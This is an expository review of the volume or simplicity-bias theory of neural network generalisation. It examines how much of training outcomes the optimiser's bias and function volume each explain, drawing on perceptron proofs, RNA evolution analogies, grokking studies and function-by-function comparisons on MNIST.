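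He and colleagues restore a Bayesian interpretation while training every layer. They add to each network a random function that stays fixed during training and supplies the missing variance. The trained networks are then exact posterior samples in the infinite-width limit, but for a prior with kernel Θ instead of K. Because this method changes the prior, it doesn't make ordinary training follow the volumes of the original network. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks*, note that gradient descent on one wide network computes the posterior mean for kernel Θ with a particular prior mean. This related result covers only the mean, so it doesn't tell us how the results of many random starts are distributed.

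### Adaptive optimisers

Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, adjusts the step size of each weight according to its recent gradients. In the two-weight example this makes no difference, because both weights always have the same gradient. If the training input is (1, 2) instead, plain gradient descent moves the weights in the ratio 1:2, while Adam moves them by equal amounts (ignoring a small constant Adam uses for numerical stability). The probability of "positive" is 0.67 under random sampling and plain gradient descent, but 0.76 under Adam.

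Scherlis and Belrose conjecture that such distortions have a consistent direction in networks. They think networks generalise well because the architecture gives simple functions more of the weight space. Natural gradient descent measures its steps by how much the function changes instead of how far the weights move, which would partly undo that advantage. They regard Adam and similar methods as approximations to natural gradient descent, and suggest that this is why these methods often generalise worse than SGD.

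Amari and colleagues provide some support for the mechanism. In linear regression from a zero start, plain gradient descent finds the function with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data, whereas natural gradient descent finds the one with the smallest average squared output over the data distribution. That average doesn't depend on how the weights encode the function, but minimising it this way requires knowing the input distribution. If the optimiser estimates its correction to the gradient from the training examples alone, its steps remain combinations of the training inputs, so it ends at the same point as plain descent. The projection argument then also applies to random starts, and there is no distortion.

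The claim about generalisation is weaker. Amari and colleagues found that natural gradient descent can generalise better than plain gradient descent when labels are noisy or the model cannot represent the true function, but that plain gradient descent does better when labels are clean and the model is well specified. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks that separate synthetic clusters of points. Gradient descent found a straight boundary and Adam found a curved one, which fits the idea that Adam is less biased towards simple functions. But Adam's boundary was closer to the best possible one, and its test accuracy was higher.

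A distortion can also fail to show up in test accuracy. In experiments on financial time series, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that the choice of optimiser can determine which near-optimal function training produces, even when the test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

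## First premise: function volumes differ by many orders of magnitude

Volume is not guaranteed to match probability exactly in ordinary networks, as it does in linear models, so the case for using it as a proxy rests on how much volumes differ. Suppose one function has 10^20 times the volume of another. An optimiser that favours the smaller one by a factor of a thousand would still find the larger one 10^17 times as often. This argument requires function volumes to differ enormously and the optimiser's bias to vary much less between functions.

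A parameter-function map has a strong bias if its function volumes differ by many orders of magnitude. In the networks researchers have sampled, the functions with the most volume are also simple, which is called simplicity bias.

### Counting functions in a small network

The seven-input network of Valle Pérez and colleagues has 2,001 weights and 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. They drew its weights at random up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions had the same volume, they would almost certainly never have seen any function twice. Instead, the frequencies closely followed a rule known as Zipf's law:

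P(r) = 1 / (r · ln N)

Here r is a function's rank, with 1 being the most common, and N is the number of possible functions. On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the million most common functions together take up about 16% of the total volume.

If the curve continues to the rarest function, volumes span about 39 orders of magnitude, though most of that range is extrapolated. A sample of 10^10 cannot resolve probabilities below about 10^−10, so the experiment directly covers roughly eight orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is more credible because the formula has no adjustable constants.

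Each function's simplicity was measured by listing its labels in the numerical order of the inputs and computing the Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity of the resulting string. This measure comes from a file compression method and counts the number of different chunks the method needs to build the string. A repeating string such as 010101… needs far fewer chunks than a random string of the same length. All the functions with high probability had low LZ complexity.

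They ran a larger test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. Random sampling would practically never produce the same labelling of 1,000 images twice, so they estimated the probabilities with the Gaussian process approximation. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. Labellings with a low ratio again had higher probabilities. This evidence is less direct, because they could check the approximation against real counts only on very small sets of inputs. The approximation agreed very well with counts from 10^7 random networks on ten images of digits.

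### A network simple enough for a proof

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that volumes are unequal even in the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. A perceptron multiplies each of its n input bits by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of the 2^n possible inputs for which it outputs 1. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of its size and the values of the other weights, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^−n.

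The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. There are 2^n equally likely patterns of signs, and each pattern gives a different t. With two inputs we can list all the cases:

| Labels on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Weights that produce them | t | Function volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Both negative | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0111 | Both positive | 3 | 1/4 |
| 0010 | First positive, second negative and larger | 1 | 1/8 |
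| 0100 | Second positive, first negative and larger | 1 | 1/8 |
| 0011 | First positive and larger, second negative | 2 | 1/8 |
| 0101 | Second positive and larger, first negative | 2 | 1/8 |

With seven inputs, the function that labels everything 0 has a volume of 1/128. Seven functions label exactly one input 1, and they share another 1/128. For t near 64, many more functions share the same volume, so each gets much less on average. Mingard and colleagues describe this as a bias towards low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function splits the inputs between the two labels. Low-entropy functions are also simple in another sense, because a short logical formula can list the few inputs with the less common label.

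Functions with the same entropy can also differ in volume. Among seven-input functions with t = 64, which all have maximum entropy, the most common were the seven that copy one of the inputs. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the conditions each function places on the weights. In the table, 0000 only requires both weights to be negative, while 0010 constrains their relative size as well as their signs, which halves the region. They found that complex functions typically need more conditions than simple ones, and they conjecture that more complex conditions go with smaller volumes.

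They also proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks without biases, adding a layer never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. In very deep networks, the two constant functions each approach half of the total volume. They found one exception to the low-entropy bias, a perceptron whose inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Opposite inputs then always get opposite labels, so every function splits the inputs evenly. The bias returned when they added layers.

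### Why a function with large volume must be simple

The perceptron proof doesn't extend to deep networks in general, but data compression theory gives a reason to expect simplicity bias there too. If many weight settings compute the same function, most of the detail in any one setting is redundant, so the function should have a much shorter description.

Suppose a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, so the seven-input network has 2^64,032 possible settings. A fairly short program can take any setting, build the network and compute its labels on all 128 inputs. In principle, the program could do this for every setting and so calculate the volume P(f) of every function f. It could then construct a code that gives common functions short codewords, much as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. The best codes use about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f, so a function with a volume of 1/1,024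 gets a codeword of about 10 bits.

The program and the codeword together are a complete description of f. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that outputs f, so it cannot be greater than the length of this description:

K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c

where c is the length of the program without the codeword. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). Each additional bit of complexity halves the largest volume that a function can have.

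No program can calculate K(f) for every f, so researchers replace it with an approximation K̃(f), such as LZ complexity, and write

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. The sign ≲ means the bound is approximate. Valle Pérez and colleagues took this formula from earlier work on input-output maps in general, where it described RNA folding and a financial model of option pricing.

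The bound implies that a function with a large volume must be simple, but it allows a simple function to have a small volume. It also doesn't imply that volumes differ. *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) points out that if all 2^128 functions had the same volume, every codeword would be 128 bits long and the inequality would still hold. The argument shows only that if there is a strong bias, it favours simple functions.

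The argument also assumes a finite list of settings, but theorists usually treat weights as continuous. This is a minor problem, because computers store weights with finite precision and one can always round continuous weights to a fine grid.

The constant c is a bigger problem for small networks. With seven inputs, a function is a list of 128 labels, which takes up as much memory as 16 characters of text. Any program that simulates a neural network is longer than that, so the strict inequality doesn't constrain the volume of any function. It becomes informative only when typical functions are much more complex than the network's description, which requires more inputs. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the rigorous result covers only functions of high enough complexity, and that theory doesn't yet fully explain why the approximate version works so well in small systems. The evidence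 for simplicity bias in small networks therefore comes from the counts.

One could also object that the argument is too general to explain anything about neural networks, since it applies to any model with many redundant settings and a simple rule for turning them into functions. Its defenders see this generality as an advantage, because other large models, such as random forests, also generalise better than classical theory would predict. But the generality also means that the bound can't explain why one architecture learns images better than another, since that depends on which simple functions have a large volume in each architecture.

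### Which kind of simplicity?

Kolmogorov complexity counts any short program as simple, including programs that a network can hardly imitate. Critics of the compression argument think the bias is towards smooth functions, whose output changes little when the input changes a little. Smooth functions are easy to compress, so they would also score as simple on other measures. However, a bias towards smoothness would mainly help a network interpolate between its training examples, while a bias towards short programs would help it find any regular pattern.

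The parity function, which outputs 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd, shows that a function can have a short program without being smooth. A program for it takes one line, but changing any input digit changes the output, so no function is less smooth. In the supplement to their paper on simplicity bias, Mingard, Rees and colleagues report that networks can do worse than random guessing when they learn parity from examples. This result fits a bias towards smooth functions better than a bias towards functions with short programs.

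Another example is the five-input function whose truth table is the string 1001 repeated eight times. It outputs 1 exactly when the last two digits of the input are equal. It didn't come up once in 10^8 random networks, so its volume is probably below about 3 × 10^−8, which is small for such a simple function. Its volume could still be above the average for the 2^32 functions of five inputs, which is 2.3 × 10^−10.

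Recognising palindromes is harder still for a fully connected network, because it has to compare the first digit with the last, the second with the second-last and so on. Each comparison is a 1001 function. A program can do all of them in one short loop, but the network has no loops and needs separate weights for each pair.

Copying a string of digits to the output has the same problem, even though it is a smooth function. Consider seven perceptrons side by side, each of which has to copy a different digit. For each perceptron, the seven copying functions are equally likely by symmetry and together have at most 1/128 of the volume, so each has at most 1/896. The chance that all seven perceptrons copy the right digit is then at most (1/896)^7, or about 2 × 10^−21. The chance that all seven output 0 on every input is (1/128)^7, or about 2 × 10^−15. The all-zero function therefore has at least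 800,000 times the volume of the copying function, although both have very short programs.

Such a network can also fail to learn copying from examples. If the training set contains only odd numbers in binary, the last digit is always 1, and the network tends to copy that digit incorrectly when given an even number.

Defenders of simplicity bias accept these examples. They claim only that functions with large volumes are simple, which is all the bound implies. In the supplement, Mingard and colleagues add that simple functions with small volumes should be rare in total, because only unusually simple weight settings can produce them and nearly all settings are complex.

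A separate objection is that representing a function as a string of labels leaves out the distances between inputs. These distances matter for real inputs such as photographs, because in practice we care about how a network treats images close to those it has seen. Entropy, for example, depends only on how many inputs have the label 1, so shuffling the labels at random would leave it unchanged while destroying any pattern a network could learn. LZ complexity keeps some of the structure because it is computed with the inputs in numerical order, but the researchers chose that order.

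The reply is that sampling experiments need a finite set of functions to count, and that the choice of measure seems to matter little. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern with LZ complexity, with the length of the shortest logical formula they could find, and with two measures of how often neighbouring inputs have different labels. The last two take distance between inputs into account. This answers the objection for binary inputs but is less convincing for images. Mingard and colleagues say in their supplement that they knew of no such comparisons for popular image datasets.

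The choice of measure matters for guessing, without sampling, which functions have large volumes. It matters less for predicting training, because the optimiser could follow volume whether the large volumes belong to smooth functions or to functions with short programs.

### Weakening the bias

In most networks, researchers cannot change the strength of the simplicity bias much, so it is hard to tell whether the bias or something else makes networks generalise. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using tanh units. A tanh unit passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and its behaviour depends heavily on the size of the starting weights, σ_w. When σ_w is small, differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer until all inputs give nearly the same output. When σ_w is large,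 differences grow, and two similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs. This is called the chaotic regime, and in networks without bias terms it begins at σ_w = 1.

They drew 10^8 random settings of a ten-layer tanh network with seven binary inputs, for values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the volumes resembled those of a ReLU network. The bias weakened as σ_w rose, but even at σ_w = 8 they estimated that the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average volume.

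They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the σ_w = 8 network made far more errors than the σ_w = 1 network. In a related test with 100 training inputs and 10^4 samples, they found no solutions with an LZ complexity above about 70 for σ_w = 1, and none below about 70 for σ_w = 8.

A factor of 10^25 is too small to offset the number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each one's volume falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is close to the measured result at σ_w = 1. If volumes fall slightly more slowly, say as 2^(−0.9K), the functions with complexity 110 together have 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much volume as those with complexity 10. At σ_w = 8, nearly all the volume belongs to complex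 functions, and even the simplest functions have a volume of only about 3 × 10^−14.

Very unequal volumes are therefore not enough for good generalisation. The volumes must also fall fast enough as function complexity increases.

Larger starting weights affect training as well as the volumes, so the extra errors might have come from the optimiser. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained functions from volumes alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied it by the total volume at that level. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks at both values of σ_w, for three target functions and several sizes of training set. This is good evidence that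 the change in volumes caused most of the change in results. But the test groups functions by complexity, so it doesn't show whether training finds each function in proportion to its volume.

The same pattern appeared on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. As σ_w and depth increased, test errors rose and random networks became more likely to compute complex functions. These networks were too large for the full prediction from volumes to be computed.

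The bias disappears in the extreme case. Mingard and colleagues show in the supplement that the outputs of an infinitely wide and deep tanh network on different inputs become independent as σ_w grows without limit, so every labelling of m inputs has the same volume, 2^−m. Volume would then be no help in predicting which of the fitting functions training finds, and even a slight preference of the optimiser would decide the outcome. Louis likewise notes that the correlation between function volume and optimiser probability may start to disappear as the bias weakens.

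ReLU networks don't have a chaotic regime of this kind. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number only rescales the output, so every label stays the same. Practitioners also rarely initialise tanh networks deep in the chaotic regime, so the loss of bias there is weak evidence about the networks they normally train.

P(f) does not depend on the data, but its bias towards simple functions stops helping when the data have no simple pattern. The σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 networks both did badly on very complex target functions. On image data, the gap between strongly and weakly biased networks narrowed as the researchers randomised more of the labels.

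## Second premise: the optimiser's own preferences are small by comparison

Large differences in volume help to predict training only if the optimiser doesn't cancel them. If D(f) is the optimiser's distortion of f, the ratio of P_OPT to P_B, taking logarithms gives

log P_OPT(f|S) = log P_B(f|S) + log D(f)

With logarithms to base 10, a change of 1 in a term is one order of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues estimated that P_B varies over hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data. If D varies over only one or two, the first term accounts for almost all the variation in the log probability that the optimiser finds a function.

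They present this as a heuristic argument, which works only if the differences in volume outweigh the "myriad other factors" that affect training. They also cite a very similar 2017 argument by Wu, Zhu and E.

### When the order of functions survives

Let σ_B be the standard deviation of log P_B across functions and σ_D that of log D. If the two terms are independent, their variances add, and the correlation between log P_B and log P_OPT is

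σ_B / √(σ_B² + σ_D²)

If volume has a spread of 10 orders of magnitude and the optimiser's preferences have a spread of 1, the correlation is 0.995. If both terms also follow bell curves, volume puts 97% of pairs of functions in the right order. When both spreads are 1 order of magnitude, the correlation is 0.71 and volume orders 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even with a correlation of 0.995, errors can be large. If σ_D is 1, the estimate for a single function is typically off by a factor of 10, and the estimated ratio between two functions by a factor of about 26. Volume could then indicate which of two functions is more common, but not whether the rarer one comes up once in a thousand runs or once in ten thousand.

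One objection is that distortion may depend on volume. For example, an optimiser might favour complex functions, which tend to have small volumes. This barely lowers the correlation as long as σ_D is small. With spreads of 10 and 1, the correlation is at least about 0.995 however the two terms are related. But a systematic preference is also a reason to expect a large σ_D. Suppose D is proportional to 1/√P_B, so that P_OPT is proportional to √P_B. A function with 10^20 times the volume of another is then found only 10^10 times as often. The functions keep their order and the correlation is exactly 1, but the optimiser could be more likely to find a complex function than a simple one, because the probability of each function may now fall more slowly with complexity than the number of functions grows.

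### When the total for a class is wrong

A good correlation between volume and probability can be misleading when the question is about a class of functions, such as all those that generalise badly. Suppose one simple function holds 0.9 of the volume among fitting weights, and 10^12 complex functions share the other 0.1 equally. Suppose also that the optimiser's preferences multiply the odds of each complex function, relative to the simple one, by 30. The odds of the simple function against the complex group are then 0.9 to 3, so 77% of runs end at a complex function.

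The simple function is still 3 × 10^11 times as common as any single complex one, and a plot of log P_OPT against log P_B would look perfect, because the distortion covers only 1.5 orders of magnitude while the volumes cover 13. But predicting the total for a class requires the distortion to be small compared with the ratio between the class totals, which is only 9 to 1.

Mingard and colleagues saw something similar when they randomised 20% of the training labels for handwritten digits. They compared functions by the labels they gave 50 test images. Functions that appeared in both training and random sampling accounted for 99.3% of the sampling probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training reached nearly all the functions with large volumes, but about three runs in four ended at functions that sampling never produced. The average test error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for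 sampling.

They think the likely cause is that noisy labels make the volumes of the fitting functions less unequal. Part of the gap could also come from sampling with the Gaussian process approximation instead of real networks.

### The arrival of the frequent

Biology has a well-studied example of a search that follows volume. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of bases and folds when some bases pair up. The pattern of pairs is its secondary structure, or "shape" for short. Many sequences fold into the same shape, just as many weight settings compute the same function. The share of all sequences that fold into a shape is its frequency, which corresponds to function volume.

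Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, simulated how a population of fixed size N finds new shapes. In each generation, the simulation draws N parents at random, favouring fitter ones, and gives each draw one offspring. Each of the L bases in the offspring mutates with a small probability μ. The population starts with a shape q that is fitter than the alternatives, so it keeps that shape. It can still drift between sequences that fold into q, and occasionally a mutation produces a different shape.

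Let φ be the probability that a mutation turns q into another shape p, averaged over all sequences that fold into q. There are about NLμ mutations per generation, so the median time until p first appears is

T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

With 1,000 individuals, 12 bases and a mutation rate of 1%, there are 120 mutations per generation. A shape with φ = 10^−5 then takes about 580 generations to appear, and one with φ = 10^−7 takes about 58,000. The formula changes when mutations are so rare that the whole population shares one sequence, but T is still inversely proportional to φ. Since φ roughly equals the frequency of p, common shapes tend to appear first.

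RNA with 20 bases has about 1.1 × 10^12 sequences and 11,219 shapes. A population that started from the third most common shape found the most frequent alternatives within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, it had not found 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could produce from some sequence with the starting shape. Schaper and Louis estimated that finding all of them would take more than 10^13 generations, so discovery times range over ten orders of magnitude. Shapes with nearly the same φ differed in discovery time by only about one order of magnitude, so influences other than φ were small by comparison, as the second premise requires.

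However, φ was zero for 2,580 shapes, because no single mutation led to them from the starting shape. Some of these shapes were common overall, so their frequency would have wrongly predicted that they would be found early.

Schaper and Louis also let two shapes compete in RNA with 12 bases. Both were fitter than the starting shape, but mutations produced one of them about 45 times as often as the other. The frequent shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter.

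The rare shape loses because the population seldom finds it in time, so the result doesn't require equilibrium. An equilibrium argument would compare how long the population spends on each shape after visiting them all many times. Mingard and colleagues consider the result a better analogy for their experiments than equilibrium physics, because they mostly stop training at the first perfect fit.

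Later studies found the same pattern in nature. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, computed the shapes of random sequences with 40 to 126 bases and of natural RNA from a large database. After grouping similar shapes, they found a correlation of 0.86 to 0.95 between the random and natural frequencies, depending on length. At 126 bases, the database contained 68 shapes out of about 10^12 possible ones, and all 68 were among the 96 most common in random sampling. Biologists study some kinds of RNA more than others, so the database overrepresents the shape of transfer RNA, but a second database gave similar results.

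Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) tested the idea in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, using biomorphs, branching figures that a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins draws from nine whole-number genes. For a range of fitness values, the more common of two improved figures took over first, even though the other was fitter.

*Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation* (Martin, Schaper and colleagues, 2024) found that new shapes arrive in bursts. Only some sequences with the old shape are one mutation away from a given new shape, so the population must first drift onto one of those. The new shape then appears many times in quick succession, so even a modest advantage is usually enough for it to take over. Differences in fitness therefore matter even less than the average rate of discovery would suggest.

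The analogy with training is weakest in how the search moves. A mutation is a random draw from a sequence's neighbours, so we would expect common shapes to come up more often. Gradient descent calculates one direction and follows it. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for these cases. The "adaptive basin" of a fitness peak contains every genotype from which some series of improving mutations leads to the peak. Its "gradient basin" contains the genotypes that reach the peak by always taking the best available step. In the paper's example, always taking the best step leads to one peak, while random improving steps from the same genotype may lead to another. The gradient basin is closer to a basin of attraction in network training, but the evidence for the arrival of the frequent comes from random mutations.

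### Noisy descent in the long run

Statistical physics provides an argument about gradient descent itself. Suppose we add random noise to every step, with the same strength in all directions and everywhere in weight space. With small steps, this is called Langevin dynamics. If it runs long enough, the probability of finding the weights at θ settles at

P(θ) ∝ e^(−C(θ)/T)

Here C is the training loss, summed over all examples, plus a penalty for large weights. The temperature T sets the strength of the noise.

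Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive from this the probability that the process will be near each minimum. It is proportional to the integral of e^(−C/T) over the region around the minimum, so a wide minimum is more probable than a narrow one of the same depth. At T = 1, the process samples from a Bayesian posterior in which the penalty acts as the prior. This posterior differs somewhat from P_B, because weights that nearly fit the data still have a little probability and weights that fit it confidently get extra.

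In the earlier example with a single weight, the result of gradient descent depended on the position of the peak between f1 and f2. That position no longer matters under Langevin dynamics with weak noise, because the weight crosses the peak repeatedly. If the loss is equally low throughout both intervals, then wherever the weight starts, it spends about ten times as long at f1 as at f2, because f1's interval is ten times as wide.

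Smith and Le call the region around a minimum its "bowl of attraction". The bowl's long-run probability depends mainly on its low-loss part, not on how many starting points it contains.

The main problem is the time this takes. The average time τ needed to cross a barrier of height ΔE follows

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

so it grows exponentially as the noise gets weaker. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on three-layer linear networks with 170 weights. A penalty on large weights created a poor minimum next to a better one. From an ordinary random start, SGD reached the better minimum in about 10 epochs, but from a start inside the poor one it took about 5,500.

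For SGD, the temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate, escape times followed the formula closely. Halving the learning rate doubles the last term, so an escape that took 1,000 τ₀ would take a million τ₀. The barrier they inferred was about 50 times as high as the lowest pass between the two minima, which they attribute to the shape of the landscape in the other 169 dimensions.

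SGD's noise, which comes from the random choice of batches, is also the wrong kind. Smith and Le point out that its strength depends on the direction and on the current weights. The online post *SGD Understood through Probability Current* derives, for a model with one weight, that probability collects where the noise is weak. Simulations supported parts of the derivation but became unstable on the example that motivated it. In the extreme case of a perfect fit under squared error, every training example has a gradient of zero, so the noise vanishes and the weights stop moving, however small the region of perfect fit is.

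Some researchers conjecture that SGD with small steps approximates the Bayesian posterior. Mingard and colleagues report results consistent with this, but warn that the assumptions behind the physics may hold only on "prohibitively long time-scales".

### Grokking

Some networks compute a very different function after a long training run than after a short one. A network that groks fits its training data early on but does no better than chance on new data. After much more training on the same data, it suddenly starts to generalise. Researchers first reported this in small transformers, the architecture behind language models, trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. For example, 60 + 10 equals 3 modulo 67.

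Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured volumes in this setting. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the other half. Their sampling method, borrowed from physics, moves the network through weight space and pushes it away from combinations of training loss and test accuracy it has already visited. Once the network visits all combinations equally often, the accumulated push against each one gives the logarithm of its volume, up to a constant.

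At low training loss, weights that generalise filled much more of the space than weights that memorise. But AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that also pulls the weights towards zero, reached memorising weights first and stayed among them for a long time.

Zhang and colleagues compare this to glass. A liquid that cools quickly becomes a glass because its molecules don't have time to form a crystal, and the glass then changes very slowly towards a more stable state. In the network, training loss plays the role of energy, and AdamW reduces it so fast that the network gets stuck at weights that memorise the training data, where the gradients are tiny. They found no bottleneck of especially small volume between memorising and generalising, so they attribute the delay in generalising to slow movement.

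This is the problem of class totals again, on a much larger scale. There are roughly 10^4,100 ways to answer the held-out questions, and nearly all of them are wrong on almost every question. Since the generalising weights fill more space in total, the average generalising function must have thousands of orders of magnitude more volume than the average memorising one. Even so, a run that stops when it first fits the training data perfectly ends at a memorising function. We would expect a generalising function from the arrival of the frequent, so grokking is a counterexample in the situation for which Mingard and colleagues preferred that analogy.

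Zhang and colleagues counted all weights within fixed bounds equally instead of using the initialisation distribution, so their volumes are not quite function volumes. The scale of the weights clearly matters, because when they held the weight norm (the length of the weights treated as a vector) at 30, grokking largely disappeared and AdamW stayed close to the states with the largest volume. Large volume also didn't guarantee generalisation. On a harder formula that the network could not learn, the states with the largest volume failed on new data too.

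Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, tracked how far the weights moved in windows of 20 epochs. The distance fell about a hundredfold in the first 100 epochs and another hundredfold by epoch 10,000. They then randomly swapped about 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the path through weight space became nearly straight. This made the network generalise much sooner, and strong random noise had a similar effect. These results support the idea that ordinary training explores too little. They are weaker evidence for the comparison with glass, because the weights continued to slow down after the network had generalised.

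Ersoy and Wiesner think a barrier causes the delay. They trained a linear network on 25 examples, deliberately starting it from a poor minimum. Its test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. But because they chose that starting point and the network cannot memorise its data, the experiment shows only that a barrier could produce such a delay. The measurements by Zhang and colleagues don't rule out a barrier either, because a map with two coordinates, training loss and test accuracy, can miss barriers in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

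Another explanation does not require noise. A weak pull towards zero makes the weights drift slowly through the perfect fits towards smaller weights, and this takes longer when the pull is weaker. Training would then end at a function with small weights, which need not have a large volume. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is evidence against this as a full explanation. They built an optimiser called WanD, which adds noise and encourages exploration of high-volume states. A network trained with WanD learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, although its weight norm grew to about 175. They tested WanD only on arithmetic, where it was sensitive to its settings and unstable near the point of generalisation.

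Even after grokking, a network may not be a typical draw from the weights that generalise. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks trained on modular arithmetic with AdamW to networks sampled from high-volume states that had also learned the task. Both groups gave practically the same answers on the test set, so a comparison of P_OPT and P_B would have treated them as the same function. But after the networks had memorised additional noisy data, the sampled ones still scored about 95% on the original test, while the AdamW ones dropped to about 75%.

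## Measuring both probabilities function by function

Researchers can check whether the optimiser's preferences are small by estimating P_OPT and P_B for the same functions and comparing them. Valle Pérez and colleagues first tried this in 2018 with their seven-input network and found close agreement, with some scatter, for Adam and one other variant of SGD. Plain SGD failed to fit the training data perfectly. Mingard and colleagues then ran the comparison on ordinary datasets and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in February 2021. Much of the case for the assumption rests on their results, which later work from the same group has qualified.

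### How they estimated the two probabilities

The estimates of P_OPT came from counting how many training runs produced each string of test labels, which works only if the same string comes up many times. The test sets therefore had only 50 or 100 inputs. Doubling the test set means roughly squaring the number of runs, so an experiment that needs a million trained networks for 100 test images would need about a trillion for 200.

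A network with random weights would almost never fit 10,000 training images, so they estimated P_B with the Gaussian process for infinitely wide random networks (the NNGP). For squared-error loss, the distribution of the NNGP's outputs on the test images, given the training labels, has an exact formula. They drew outputs from this distribution, converted each one to a label by its sign, and counted how often each string of test labels appeared.

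P_B requires only the right training labels, whereas the formula requires outputs close to the targets −1 and 1, with a typical deviation of about 0.045. Mingard and colleagues expected this difference to have little effect.

Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident wrong answers. P_B has no exact formula in this case, so they used expectation propagation (EP), which replaces the true distribution with a bell curve. EP can estimate P_B for any string, however rare. But in these comparisons they applied it only to strings that training had produced, so they would have missed a function with a large volume that training never finds.

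### The main result on handwritten digits

The main experiment compared a million networks, trained with SGD and squared error to classify digits as odd or even, with a million samples from the Gaussian process. On average, the trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the 100 test images, and the samples misclassified 1.61%.

Both methods found 913 of the same functions, which made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The same few tens of functions, out of about 10^30 that fit the training data, accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), a doctoral thesis that revisits the experiment, reports that a single function with one error took up about half of the probability in each distribution.

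The two estimates for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is small compared with the range of volumes. The average fitting function has a P_B of about 10^−30, so even a function that comes up once in 100,000 samples is 25 orders of magnitude above average.

Training more clearly favoured the functions that the random sampling never produced, which account for about 23,000 of the million training runs. We can estimate the total volume of the functions a sample missed by dividing the number of functions seen exactly once by the sample size. The random sample contained at most about 1,300 distinct functions, so the estimated missed volume is roughly 0.13% or less. Training therefore favoured the missed functions, as a group, by a factor of at least about 17. They are too rare to affect the average much, but they matter for questions about rare functions.

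The 913 functions also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because their probabilities can be approximated from the error rates on individual images. Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability p_i that a network misclassifies test image i, then calculated the probability of each string as if errors on different images were independent. For example, a string with errors only on images 3 and 17 gets p_3 × p_17 times the probability of being right on every other image. The results were close to the direct counts for both SGD and random sampling.

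The p_i vary by many orders of magnitude, and a few hard images cause most of the errors. Ten such images could produce 2^10 = 1,024 different strings. If each of these images is similarly hard under training and random sampling, the two methods will automatically give similar probabilities for hundreds of functions. So the experiment is good evidence that the same images are hard for both methods, but it is not 913 separate confirmations.

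A second test set gave similar results. To cover functions they could not sample, Mingard and colleagues also used EP to estimate P_B for random strings with 0 to 100 errors. The estimates fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors. They are only approximate, since they sum to about 0.1 over all strings instead of 1. Nobody can measure how often SGD finds functions this rare by counting training runs, so the claim that SGD follows volume over the whole range is a conjecture.

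### Other datasets and architectures

The table lists the settings in which Mingard and colleagues sampled both distributions and reported the overlap. The last two columns give the probability of the functions that both methods found.

| Task and optimiser | Error, random sampling | Error, training | Shared functions' part of P_B | Shared functions' part of P_OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, SGD | 1.61% | 1.88% | 99.96% | 97.7% |
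| Movie reviews, Adadelta | 5.04% | 5.22% | 54.1% | 77.0% |
| Radar readings, Adam | 5.41% | 4.59% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
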